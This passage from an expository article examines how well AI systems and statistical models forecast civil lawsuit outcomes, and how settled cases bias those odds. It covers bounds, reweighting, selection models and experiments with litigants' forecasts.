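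The system predicted settlements too often and plaintiff wins too rarely. When it predicted a plaintiff win, it was right 77% of the time, but it made that prediction for only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win. It recognised 84% of the documents from settled cases, but 43% of its settlement predictions were wrong. A plaintiff who would go on to win in court would therefore usually have been told that she was likely to settle or lose.

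The system's most confident forecasts were far more reliable. Forecasts that gave a plaintiff win more than a 90% chance were correct 97% of the time, and the equivalent forecasts of a loss were correct 95% of the time. Only about one document in 20 produced a forecast this confident. "Correct" means only that the forecast matched the coded outcome, and some of the coded losses may have been private settlements.

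The five most useful inputs were all plaintiff win rates in similar earlier cases. Knowing the judge and the law firms added little once the system had the filings and the similar cases. Past win rates depend partly on which cases settle. If employers settle nearly every claim like the one in question, few similar plaintiffs will have won a judgment, however strong their claims were. Lera and colleagues note that a low win rate among similar cases may therefore indicate that a judgment for the plaintiff is unlikely, but not whether she will lose or settle.

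### Why more information did not help in hard cases

To compare easy and hard cases, Lera and colleagues measured how widely each forecast spread its probability over the three outcomes. Their measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. A forecast that gives one outcome a probability of 100% has an entropy of 0. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of about 0.80, and an even three-way split has the maximum, about 1.10.

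They then compared the full system with a simpler one that used only basic information, such as the court, the type of case, the kinds of parties and the rulings on motions. Overall, the extra information raised accuracy only from 58% to 61%. In the most predictable fifteenth of the documents, the two systems' predictions differed 3% of the time, and the full system was right in 90% of those instances. In the least predictable fifteenth, the predictions differed 45% of the time, and the simpler system was right slightly more often.

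The full system gained up to nine percentage points in fairly clear cases and nothing in the hardest ones. The law on those disputes may be unsettled, or the decisive facts may never have reached the record, but the data are not enough to tell which. Part of the pattern also comes from how the researchers ranked the documents. They used the full system's own uncertainty, so the hardest group consists of cases that remained uncertain even with the extra information. Still, an AI advisor that asks for more and more documents may sound better informed about a hard case without giving better odds.

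Predictability varied widely by type of case, with tort cases the most predictable and business, intellectual property and property disputes the least. Waldfogel's estimates from trial rates had suggested the opposite for torts. Both can be right, because Waldfogel estimated the parties' uncertainty in cases that reached trial, while the forecasts cover all filed cases with a recorded ending. If the clear tort cases end early, the few that reach trial could be very hard to predict.

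The same sorting seems to continue throughout the life of a case. Average entropy, which is higher when outcomes are harder to predict, rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest, but among cases of the same final length it stayed between 0.82 and 0.84. The hard cases had been hard from the start, and they made up a larger share of the remaining cases as the easy ones ended. A system's average accuracy over all documents may therefore overstate its accuracy for someone whose case has already lasted years.

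Lera and colleagues also found that settlement was most common at low to intermediate uncertainty, where more than half of the documents came from cases that settled. The share was about a quarter for the most predictable documents and about a third for the least predictable. In Priest and Klein's model, two sides should settle if both know who will win. But Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases in real courts have only one active side, because the defendant never responds or the judge quickly dismisses a hopeless claim.

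They warn that their measure of uncertainty produces part of this hump by itself. It counts settlement as one of three outcomes, and the system's near-certain forecasts were mostly of wins and losses, so few of the most predictable cases could be settlements. A completely uncertain forecast gives settlement a one-in-three chance, and about a third of those cases did settle. A better test would measure only the uncertainty between a win and a loss, and compare it with which cases settled. Until someone runs that test, the hump is poor evidence about why people settle.

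Accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers trained the system on some states and tested it on others. The test cases still came from the same kinds of record, so this was a milder change than going from recorded lawsuits to disputes that leave no record.

### Settlement forecasts outside court

Japan's records of financial complaints are rare public records in which settlement is the main outcome. Industry bodies mediate between customers and banks, insurers or securities firms, and publish short accounts of each side's position. This mediation is a form of alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which means resolving disputes outside court. Tamura (2026), in *Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR*, used 10,307 of these disputes to predict which would settle.

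A Japanese language model that Tamura trained on the two sides' claims reached an F1 score of 0.73. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.72 with no examples and 0.75 when it also saw the five most similar past cases and their outcomes. In securities disputes, however, GPT-5 scored 0.72 without the similar cases and 0.71 with them, while the smaller trained model scored 0.80. Tamura suggests that these disputes were too varied for the search to find good matches.

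The bodies' settlement rates were 28% in life insurance, 60% in securities and 63% in banking. These differences make the scores harder to interpret. If the scores refer to the settled cases, as seems likely, a system that always answered "settlement" would score about 0.64 overall. In banking it would score about 0.77, and no tested system scored above 0.75.

The test includes settled disputes but has other gaps. Tamura removed the complaints that the bodies had rejected as ineligible, so the forecasts do not apply to a customer who does not yet know whether a body will accept her complaint. The test also omits complaints that a bank resolved by itself, because they never reached these bodies. The descriptions of the claims come from records published with the outcomes, so they may contain hints about the outcomes, and some of the records may have been in GPT-5's training data. The forecasts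 also do not cover how much a customer would get.

### Forecasting the Supreme Court

Researchers can get much better records from the US Supreme Court. Before the justices rule, researchers can read the lower court's decision, both sides' written arguments and a transcript of the hearing. The systems usually predict whether the Court will reverse or affirm the lower court's decision.

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a version of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 on cases from the terms that began in 2010 to 2023 and tested it on 56 cases from the term that began in October 2024. The model estimated each justice's chance of voting to reverse, and a simulation combined the votes into a forecast for the case. Meta released Llama 3.1 before the 2024 term began, so the underlying model could not have memorised the outcomes. However, Stiglitz used other language models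 to extract the legal issues from the documents, and their output could have contained hints about the outcomes if their training data included the decisions.

The model was right in 46 cases, or 82%. Human forecasters on a prediction website were right in 76%, and always answering "reverse" would have been right in 73%. The model's advantage over the constant answer comes from nine cases in which it predicted that the Court would affirm, seven of them correctly. Nine tosses of a fair coin would give at least seven heads about 9% of the time, so the advantage is promising but could be luck.

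Much of the model's success depended on the hearing transcripts. When Stiglitz trained it without them, accuracy fell to 71%, slightly below that of always predicting the same outcome. A party who wants odds before asking the Court to take a case will have no transcript, so the 82% accuracy figure does not apply to her.

Stiglitz also used the forecasts to test Priest and Klein's idea that the cases left for courts are close. A 50% win rate could come from close cases or from a mixture of hopeless and certain ones, and a researcher can use forecasts to distinguish the two. The model's probabilities of reversal averaged about 0.65 and clustered in the middle, and very few cases looked like certain losses for either side. Stiglitz concluded that the results largely support Priest and Klein.

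He argues that the average is above 50% because the justices choose their own cases. They are more likely to take a case when they suspect that the lower court got it wrong, which adds a second stage of selection after the parties' choices. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the test. Justices have little reason to take a case with an obvious answer, so their choices alone could produce a set of close cases, even if the parties' decisions to settle had no effect.

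A model's uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of how close the cases were. A model that gave every case the Court's usual chance of reversal would be well calibrated, but its middling forecasts would make every case look close. Stiglitz's model clearly distinguished between cases, since every forecast it made with at least 75% confidence was correct. But a better model might show that some of the apparently close cases were predictable. The forecasts also reflect what the model could infer from the documents, which may differ from what the parties believed when they decided to keep litigating.

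### Newer language models

General-purpose language models can make such forecasts without special training. Stiglitz cites a 2026 study in which Amit Haim and colleagues asked several models about cases from the term that began in October 2023. The models were right in 76% to 82% of cases, slightly less often than the human forecasters for that term.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all released in 2025, on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but the usual scores overstated the models' ability. Much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment and had little to do with the legal questions in the case.

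The models also predicted too many decisions split along ideological lines, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court later decided on narrow, technical grounds. One possible cause is selection in their training text. Newspapers give far more space to a bitter split over a famous case than to a unanimous ruling on procedure, although unanimous rulings are common. In the term that Stiglitz tested, 23 decisions were unanimous and nine split six to three. Stillwell and Harrington's results fit this explanation, but the models could also make the same mistake by giving too much weight to each justice's politics.

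One term is also a small sample. Legalytics, a newsletter on court statistics, counted 56 signed decisions in cases argued between October 2025 and April 2026. With 56 cases, a system whose true accuracy is 75% could easily score from about 64% to 86%. The 495 individual votes in those decisions provide less evidence than 495 separate cases would, because predictions about votes in the same case tend to be right or wrong together.

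There is less evidence about commercial products than about bare language models, though lawyers are more likely to use the products. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a test in which three products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, were given the same materials from a pending case about a police demand for location data. Because the case was still pending, the products could not have remembered the decision. But one case is not enough to tell how often a product is right, let alone whether its odds are calibrated.

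### Why good scores do not carry over to settled disputes

A system's odds could be badly wrong for people whose disputes would have settled, even if its developer has fixed every fault described so far. This could happen with a system that reads only early documents, has memorised nothing, and gave calibrated odds in a test on thousands of later judgments.

Suppose 100 workers file almost identical overtime claims. In 50 of the cases, the employer admitted in an internal email that it knew about the unpaid hours. The email would come out in court, but neither the worker nor the system knows about it at the start. Workers would win 90% of the cases with an email and 30% of those without one. Employers settle 40 of the 50 cases with an email and 10 of the 50 without one.

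| Claims | Number | Wins if a court decided them | Plaintiff win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by a court | 50 | 21 | 42% |
| Settled | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The system cannot distinguish the claims from one another, so after training on the judgments it gives every worker a 42% chance of winning. If employers behave the same way next year, workers will again win 42% of the decided cases, and the system will pass its test. Yet a court would have found for 78% of the workers who settled. If the system predicted only the likelier outcome, it would predict that every worker would lose, which would be right in 58% of the decided cases but only 22% of the settled ones.

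In general, let $s$ be the plaintiff win rate among decided cases that look alike to the system, and $q$ the rate at which plaintiffs would have won the settled cases that look the same. If courts decide a share $d$ of these cases, the rate for all of them is

$$w = d\,s + (1-d)\,q$$

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.60. A test on judgments measures only $s$, and a good set of dockets can supply $d$, but neither gives $q$. The odds apply to every dispute only if $q$ equals $s$, meaning that among cases that look alike, the ones that settle are as strong as the rest. If workers had the better information, $q$ could instead be lower than $s$.

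Machine learning researchers use the term distribution shift for the broader problem of applying a system to cases that differ from those it learned from. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was a tenth of the rate in the national data used to build the tool. Officials can discover a mismatch like that by counting local offences, but settled lawsuits have no judgments to count.

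Adding settlement as a third outcome does not solve the problem. A system like Lera and colleagues' could correctly give each of the 100 workers a 21% chance of winning a judgment, a 29% chance of losing and a 50% chance of settling. These odds are useful to someone who wants to know how the case will probably end, but a worker with an offer wants to know what would happen if she refused it. She might reason that 21 wins for every 29 losses means a 42% chance in court. If employers make offers only in the cases they end up settling, her real chance is 78%.

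None of these studies measured how far a system's odds were off for disputes that settled, so they neither establish nor rule out an error caused by selection. Stiglitz suggests running a model on the documents from both settled and decided cases to see whether its forecasts differ between the two groups. That would reveal selection on anything visible in the documents. In the overtime example, however, the model would give all 100 workers the same 42%, so the comparison would show no selection.

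## Estimating the odds when most outcomes are missing

Nobody can look up how a settled claim would have ended in court, so any odds that cover settled claims depend on an assumption about those outcomes. Statisticians have several methods for handling missing outcomes, and each makes a different assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the corrected odds can be less accurate than the uncorrected ones. But some decisions are the same whatever one assumes, and an AI advisor can work out which ones.

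### Three numbers that advice can confuse

A plaintiff who asks how good her claim is could get the plaintiff win rate among tried cases, the chance that her own claim would win if tried, or the claim's settlement value. The win rate describes other people's trials. Her own chance depends on her evidence and the court that hears the claim. The settlement value depends on that chance, the damages, both sides' costs and how hard each side bargains.

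Suppose a claim is for $100,000, a trial would cost each side $20,000, and both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 40%. Both then gain from any settlement between $20,000 and $60,000. Gelbach (2012), in *Locking the Doors to Discovery?*, explains that economists usually predict the settlement from these two limits and the sides' relative bargaining power. With equal power, they settle at the midpoint, $40,000. If a trial would cost the defendant $50,000 instead, the midpoint rises to $55,000, although the plaintiff's chance of winning has not changed.

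A chatbot that finds a 40% win rate among tried cases and tells a user that her claim is worth $40,000 has made two leaps, first from past trials to her claim and then from her chance of winning to a dollar value.

The win rate in past trials is a fair guide to her odds if her claim will go to trial whatever anyone offers and the earlier cases got there in the same way. Suppose an insurer refuses on principle to settle whiplash claims. Its past trials include most of the whiplash claims that people pursued against it, so the claimants' win rate in those trials is a fair guide from the day she files. For insurers that do settle, the win rate at trial becomes a fair guide only once her own negotiations have failed, as in the overtime example.

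A plaintiff who still has an offer to consider is in a different position, because her claim could yet settle and the offer may itself be evidence that the claim is strong. In the earlier example with a better-informed defendant, the claims that settled had an 80% chance of winning and the ones that went to trial had a 20% chance.

### A range for 1,000 claims

An invented set of 1,000 filed claims shows how much the missing outcomes could matter.

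| How the claim ended | Claims | Won by the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 600 | Unknown |
| Ruling on a motion | 250 | 20 |
| Trial | 150 | 60 |

Plaintiffs won 40% of the tried cases and 20% of all adjudicated cases (80 of 400). Another 600 claims settled. If a court had decided those too, plaintiffs could have won anywhere from none to all of them, so their win rate across all 1,000 claims would have been between 8% and 68%.

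Economists call the two ends of such a range bounds. *Introduction to Partial Identification*, an online tutorial, recommends them as "an honest alternative to point estimation". The gap between the bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing, so a larger sample does not narrow it. In the New York closing statements, Helland and colleagues counted 292,689 cases. Courts adjudicated 3,849 of them, and plaintiffs won 1,130 of those. Without any assumption about the rest, the win rate among all the cases could be from 0.4% to 99%. In the Taiwanese records, where only 24% of cases settled and plaintiffs won about 85% of the others, the same method gives roughly 65% to 89%.

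Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the settled claims. If they were at least as strong as the tried ones, plaintiffs would have won at least 40% of them, or 240, which raises the lower bound from 8% to 32%. The doctors' reviews make this assumption plausible for malpractice claims. In other disputes, settled claims may be weaker than tried ones, for example because companies pay small sums to get rid of hopeless claims. If settled claims were no stronger than tried ones, the range would run from 8% to 32%.

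Even for malpractice, a lower bound of 32% may be too high. Plaintiffs won only 20 of the 250 claims that ended on motions, and some of the settled claims would probably have lost on a motion too. If settled claims were only as strong as adjudicated claims in general, the lower bound would be 20%.

### When the missing cases change the decision

Now suppose that the plaintiff with the $100,000 claim has a final offer of $30,000, and that going to trial would cost her another $20,000. She breaks even when her chance of winning, $p$, makes a trial worth exactly as much as the offer:

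$$p = \frac{\text{offer} + \text{cost of trial}}{\text{damages}} = \frac{30{,}000 + 20{,}000}{100{,}000} = 50\%$$

She does better on average by going to trial if her odds of winning are above 50%, and by accepting the offer if they are below it. An error in the odds matters to her only if it moves them across 50%. The table applies the same test to two other offers, for a plaintiff whose claim an advisor cannot distinguish from the other 999.

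| Final offer | Break-even chance | If the range is 8% to 68% | If the range is 32% to 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 30% | Unclear | Refuse |
| $30,000 | 50% | Unclear | Unclear |
| $50,000 | 70% | Accept | Accept |

She should accept $50,000 whatever would have happened to the settled claims. An advisor that quoted 20% when the true odds were 60% would still be right to recommend that offer. The right advice on the $10,000 offer depends on whether settled claims were as strong as tried ones. Similarly, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that it is sometimes possible to prove that one algorithm is more accurate than another for both of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

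Even the narrower range doesn't settle whether she should accept the $30,000 offer. If her chance is really 32%, refusing costs her $18,000 on average, and if it is 68%, accepting costs her the same amount. She may then reasonably decide on other grounds, such as whether she could afford to lose $20,000.

The break-even point also depends on who pays for the trial. In New York, Helland and colleagues found that lawyers' fees were almost always a third of what remained after expenses, and that expenses were typically only about 3% of the recovery. Suppose her lawyer takes a third either way and the $20,000 is the value of the lawyer's own time. She would get $20,000 from the settlement or $66,667 from a win, so she breaks even at a 30% chance of winning. The lawyer would get $10,000 from the settlement or $33,333 from a win, but a trial would take $20,000 of work, so the lawyer breaks even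 at 90%. If the chance of winning is 50%, she should refuse the offer, but the lawyer would prefer her to accept it, so an advisor's recommendation has to depend on whose decision it is meant to help.

### Reweighting by recorded features

Settled and decided claims often differ in ways visible in the file. Suppose half of the 1,000 plaintiffs have a signed contract.

| | Settled | Adjudicated | Won by the plaintiff | Plaintiff win rate, adjudicated |
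|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | 400 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| No signed contract | 200 | 300 | 30 | 10% |

Claims with a contract make up half of all claims but only a quarter of the adjudicated ones. Reweighting corrects this imbalance by counting each adjudicated claim as the number of filed claims it represents. A claim with a contract counts as five (500/100), and one without a contract counts as about 1.67 (500/300). This raises the estimated win rate for all claims from 20% to 30%.

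This is correct only if settled claims would have won as often as decided claims with the same recorded features, a condition statisticians call "missing at random". The condition fails when the parties settle because of something not in the file, such as the employer's internal email in the earlier overtime example.

Liu and colleagues also require "strict overlap", which here means that a reasonable share of every kind of claim must reach a decision. If defendants settled all 500 contract claims, there would be no decided contract claims to count more heavily. If courts decided just two, each would represent 250 claims, and a different result in one would move the overall estimate by 25 percentage points.

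Reweighting requires the features of the settled claims but not their outcomes, so court dockets can supply much of the data. Lera and colleagues, for example, used a language model to record the relief sought and the evidence mentioned in filings.

### Selection models

To learn about differences that nobody recorded, researchers need something that affects whether claims settle but has nothing to do with how strong they are. A court's backlog might work. Suppose two courts receive the same mix of claims, but one has a much longer wait for trial, which pushes more people to settle. Of every 100 claims, the fast court tries 30, and plaintiffs win 12 of those. The slow court tries 10, and plaintiffs win 2.

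If delay only turns trials into settlements, the fast court's 30 trials consist of ten claims like those tried in the slow court and 20 that would have settled there. Those 20 account for the other ten wins, so their chance of winning was 50%. By comparing the courts, we can therefore estimate how strong some settled claims were, but we learn nothing about the 70 claims that settle in both.

A selection model of the kind that the economist James Heckman published in 1979 fills that gap with a formula. It has one equation for whether a court decides a claim and another for the result, and it allows the unrecorded influences on the two to be related. For the size of an award, $Y$, the average among decided claims is

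$$E[Y \mid \text{decided}] = \beta x + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\phi(\gamma z)}{\Phi(\gamma z)}$$

$x$ is the recorded features that affect the award, and $z$ is the features that affect whether a court decides the claim, including the backlog. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure the strength of those effects. $\sigma$ is the typical size of the unrecorded influences on the award, and $\rho$ is their correlation with the unrecorded influences on whether a court decides the claim. $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve, and $\Phi$ is again the share of it below a given point. The second term corrects for selection. It is negative if claims with unexpectedly high damages tend to settle, and it is largest in magnitude for the kinds of claim that courts rarely decide.

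Hylton and Kim note that this method needs data on settled cases as well as decided ones, which researchers seldom have. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, explain that without a believable backlog variable or a substitute, the correction comes entirely from the assumed bell curve. They add that the theory of litigation rarely suggests such a variable. Even a backlog could fail, because plaintiffs with strong claims might choose the faster court, or witnesses might forget what they saw during a long wait.

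### A correction that uses only decided cases

Hylton and Kim propose a way to manage without any records of settled cases. They rearrange the earlier condition for trial to put the damages, $J$, on one side. With the estimates $P_p$ and $P_d$ and the costs $C_p$ and $C_d$ now referring to an appeal, a dispute reaches an appeal decision when

$$J > \frac{C_p + C_d}{P_p - P_d}$$

Appeal decisions therefore leave out claims that were too small to be worth fighting over. That threshold differs from case to case and nobody observes it, so Hylton and Kim estimate it from clues in the published opinion. They use the number of lawyers and the length of the opinion as signs of cost, and facts such as whether the plaintiff won at trial and whether the defendant blamed the person who had died as signs of disagreement. They then find the damages equation and thresholds that together best fit the awards.

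They tested the correction on 136 Louisiana appeal decisions about wrongful deaths from 1901 to 1950. An ordinary regression found that families of white victims received about $4,006 more than families of black victims, after adjusting for the victim's wage, sex and occupation and for whether a widow with children survived. With the correction, the difference was $6,152, about 54% larger. The model can explain the increase. If courts valued black victims' lives less, more of those families' claims would have fallen below the threshold and settled, so the record would contain mainly the ones with unusually high damages.

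That explanation is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it. There are no settled cases to check the answer against, and with 136 decisions the 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from about $3,800 to $8,500. The method also assumes that disputes continue because both sides are optimistic, that each side thinks only about the current stage of the case, and that the unrecorded influences follow bell curves. If private information caused the trials, the threshold would be wrong. Hylton and Kim call the study largely a "proof of concept". It estimates damages, and they leave outcomes such as winning or losing to future research.

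### Measuring a change in the law

Measuring only the effect of a new rule is somewhat easier, but a simple comparison of rates can still mislead. In *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), the US Supreme Court allowed federal judges to demand more factual detail before letting a lawsuit proceed. Several researchers then compared the share of motions to dismiss that judges granted before and after these decisions. Gelbach showed that researchers can learn little from this comparison about what judges did, because the parties also react to the rule.

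For example, suppose a defendant would save $250,000 by getting a case dismissed, and the motion costs $26,000. With a 10% chance of success, the motion is worth $25,000, so she does not file. With a 14% chance, it is worth $35,000, so she files, although it will probably fail. Some plaintiffs expect to lose under the new rule and do not sue.

Gelbach illustrated the result with three invented sets of cases. In each set, 40 cases would face a motion under either rule, and the new rule leads judges to dismiss eight that would have survived under the old one.

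| How the parties react | Granted under the old rule | Granted under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 20 of 40 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Defendants file more motions, some plaintiffs do not sue | 25 of 50 (50%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |
| The same, but fewer of the extra motions succeed | 25 of 50 (50%) | 31 of 70 (44%) |

Across the rows, the grant rate rises, stays the same or falls, even though judges change in the same way in each. Gelbach therefore uses the number of dismissals instead of the rate. In the middle row, judges grant ten more motions under the new rule, which is 14% of the 70 motions filed. The rule actually harmed 21% of those 70 plaintiffs. The 14% estimate is too low because five cases that judges would have dismissed under the old rule never reach a judge under the new one. Missing cases of this kind can only lower the estimate, so it is a safe minimum.

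Using data from the Federal Judicial Center, Gelbach estimated that the new standard harmed at least 15% of plaintiffs who faced such motions in job discrimination cases, 18% in civil rights cases and 21% in most other cases. These estimates assume that the number of underlying disputes stayed steady. If a recession produces more weak lawsuits, judges will dismiss more of them whatever the rule, so Gelbach left out cases about financial instruments. In *Can the Dark Arts of the Dismal Science Shed Light*, a later reply to critics, Gelbach (2014) objected to treating lawsuits like balls drawn from an urn, since litigants change their behaviour when the rules change. An AI advisor should not conclude from a stable dismissal rate that a complaint with few details is as safe as it used to be.

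Helland and Yoon used bounds to study a different change. From 1980 to 1985, Florida made the loser of a malpractice case pay the winner's legal costs. They assumed that anyone who would settle under this rule would also settle under the American rule, where each side pays its own costs. If so, trials under the Florida rule include every claim that would go to trial under the American rule, plus some others.

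Suppose 10% of claims go to trial under the usual rule and 12.5% under the Florida rule. A fifth of the trials under the Florida rule happen only because of that rule, but nobody knows which ones. Removing the highest fifth of the Florida awards gives the lowest possible average for the remaining claims, and removing the lowest fifth gives the highest possible average. Comparing both averages with the average under the usual rule puts bounds on the Florida rule's effect.

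Using this method, Helland and Yoon found that the rule raised the median award at trial and the average settlement. When they allowed the rule to affect which claims plaintiffs dropped, the settlement result no longer held under the most extreme assumptions. The main assumption could also be wrong, because people who dislike risk may settle more readily when losing costs more. The bounds describe a rule's effect on a group of claims, so they do not give a new plaintiff her odds.

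### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers have studied much the same problem outside civil litigation. A court may want to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing if released on bail, but it can observe this only for defendants whom a judge released. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the term selective labels for outcomes that exist only because of a decision-maker's earlier choice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that what would have happened to the jailed defendants had they been released cannot be determined without further assumptions. Litigation is more complicated because two opposed parties make the choice together, and either may know something that is not in the file.

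One remedy uses disagreements between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the fact that a defendant whom one judge jails might have gone free under another. Comparing a fast court with a slow one relies on the same idea. An insurer could do something similar by randomly assigning claims to staff who differ in how readily they settle. It still wouldn't know how the claims that every staff member would settle would have turned out in court.

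The usual corrections for missing outcomes face a serious obstacle when experienced staff always make the same choice about a certain kind of case. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that these corrections often fail even when the file contains everything relevant. They suggest treating the experts' agreement as evidence, so that a system could learn from their choice in place of the missing outcome.

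*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this approach in simulations modelled on a child-abuse hotline, where outcomes are known only for the reports that staff decide to pursue. All the methods that learned from outcomes became less accurate when some outcomes were missing. The method that also learned from consistent expert choices did best, except when its assumption failed. A legal advisor could similarly count a type of claim as strong if insurers always pay it. That might work for drivers hit from behind at a red light. It would fail for small nuisance claims, which insurers may always pay because defending them would cost more.

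The problem could get worse if many people follow an AI advisor. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses models whose scores determine which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose an advisor gives a certain kind of claim a 20% chance of winning when the true chance is 60%, and everyone who asks settles for little. Courts then decide none of these claims, so no judgment exposes the error. If the advisor had said 80% when the true chance was 40%, its users would have gone to trial and often lost, and retraining on those losses could correct the error. Errors that discourage plaintiffs may therefore last longer than errors that encourage them.

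### Records of settled claims

Better data would reduce the need for assumptions. Since 1975, Florida has required malpractice insurers to report every claim they close, including claims that never reached a court. Helland and Yoon had records of 59,573 of these claims, showing whether each was dropped, settled or decided by a court, what the insurer paid and what the defence cost. New York's closing statements also cover claims that ended before a lawsuit, which made up 45% of the cases Helland and colleagues counted. A system trained on dockets would miss all of these claims.

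Such records are most useful for estimating what a claim might settle for. Half of the New York settlements were between about $4,800 and $37,500, and a developer with the underlying files could give a narrower range for a particular injury. The main difficulty is getting access. Helland and colleagues needed the presiding judge's order and had to accept strict confidentiality conditions. The New York records are also incomplete, since they mainly cover injury and property damage claims by clients of contingent-fee lawyers. Of more than 16,000 statements about federal cases, only 44 reported a court decision, which suggests that lawyers often failed to file statements.

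A settlement amount is weak evidence of who would have won. Suppose a $100,000 claim settled for $30,000, a trial would have cost each side $20,000, and the two sides agreed about the odds. The plaintiff would have accepted $30,000 if her chance of winning was 50% or less, and the defendant would have paid it if her chance was 10% or more, so the settlement is consistent with any chance from 10% to 50%.

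To learn how strong settled claims were, someone has to judge them, as the doctors did with the malpractice files, but a modest sample can be enough. Suppose retired judges read a random 60 of the 600 settled files in the invented example and say they would have found for the plaintiff in 30. The estimated win rate for all 1,000 claims is then 8% + 0.6 × 50% = 38%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. This narrows the range from 8–68% to 30–46%, which is entirely below the 50% break-even point, so the plaintiff should accept the $30,000. This assumes that the reviewers decide as a court would and that the files contain what a trial would have brought out.

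### What to state with the odds

Without such a review, an advisor could still give the plaintiff an accurate answer in a few sentences:

> These odds come from 1,000 similar claims filed in this state. Courts decided 400 of them. The other 600 settled, so nobody knows how they would have ended in court. If the settled claims were at least as strong as the tried ones, claims like yours would win between 32% and 68% of the time. A trial is worth more than this offer only if your chance of winning is above 50%. The range includes 50%, so these figures do not show which choice is better.

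The answer states the reference class so that she can check whether her claim belongs in it, and the class should change as the case proceeds. Once her claim has survived the motions that could end it, the class should exclude the 250 claims that ended on motions and any that settled before that stage. If 300 of the settlements came later, the class is those 300 and the 150 tried claims. The range without assumptions becomes 13% to 80%, and the assumption about settled claims raises the lower end to 40%.

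She also needs to know what is missing and what the advisor has assumed about it, because she or her lawyer may have reason to disagree. An employment lawyer might know that local employers settle with nearly everyone who sues, so the settled claims could be weaker than the tried ones. In that case, the advisor should use a range of 8% to 32%, and she should accept the offer.

A plaintiff who reads a range as wide as "32% to 68%" may remember only the 68%, since research cited by Lera and colleagues shows that litigants and their lawyers tend to be overconfident. Giving the break-even point alongside the range may help, because it shows her that refusing $30,000 makes financial sense only if her chance of winning is in the upper half of the range.

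## Experiments that give forecasts to the parties

An AI advisor's odds can change a dispute only if they differ from what the two sides already believe. Litigants and lawyers are often too optimistic, so an accurate forecast could help them. But if both sides replace their own guesses with the same forecast, they will make the same mistake when it is wrong.

### How well people forecast on their own

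*The New Settlement Tools* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018) describes a 1993 experiment in which George Loewenstein and colleagues gave 160 students identical facts about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000, and randomly assigned each student to one side. The students predicted what a judge would award, with a small reward for accuracy. Those on the plaintiff's side predicted $38,953 on average, and those on the defendant's side $24,426. The two sides disagreed even more about what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement ($37,028 against $19,318).

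Private information cannot explain these gaps, because everyone had read the same facts. A difference of about $14,500 in the predicted award is enough to prevent a settlement if a trial would cost the two sides less than that in total.

Practising lawyers are optimistic too. In a 2010 study that Chao and colleagues also describe, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American litigators about a case they expected to go to trial within a year. Each lawyer named a minimum goal and estimated the chance of achieving it. The median estimate was 70%, but only 56% of the lawyers achieved their goal, whether by settlement or at trial. This suggests that lawyers are poorly calibrated, at least in cases that seem to be heading for trial, since those with more realistic expectations may already have settled.

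In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) compared the last settlement proposals in 2,054 Californian cases with what a judge, jury or arbitrator later awarded. They counted a side as making an error if it did no better than the proposal it had rejected. Plaintiffs made errors in 61% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants made errors in 24%, but at an average cost of $1.14 million.

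Even people who knew their exact odds would make many such errors, so the 61% doesn't by itself show poor judgment. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning $100,000 should turn down $20,000 if a trial costs her little, but 60% of the time she will end up with less than the offer. Kiser and colleagues' figures imply an average award of about $536,000, compared with an average last offer of about $112,000 and an average last demand of about $667,000. Before legal costs, plaintiffs as a group therefore got more than they had been offered, and defendants as a group paid less than plaintiffs had demanded.

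The sample is also selected, as Kiser and colleagues acknowledge, because it contains only disputes that failed to settle. If overconfidence prevents settlement, overconfident people will be overrepresented in it. An advisor that cited the 61% to persuade every plaintiff to accept an offer would treat tried cases as if they represented all cases.

### A calculator in Mexico City's labour court

Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, tested the effect of giving people in real disputes personal forecasts. They worked with Mexico's largest labour court, which receives more than 35,000 cases a year and finishes fewer than 30,000. Nearly all come from dismissed workers who say their employers owe them severance pay. The legal minimum is 90 days' wages, but only 27% of the plaintiffs surveyed knew that.

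Plaintiffs put their chance of winning at about 80%. The estimate from the researchers' model was 41% in the first phase of the experiment and 33% in the second. In the first phase, employers' lawyers gave their own side a 68% chance, so the two sides' estimates added up to 147%.

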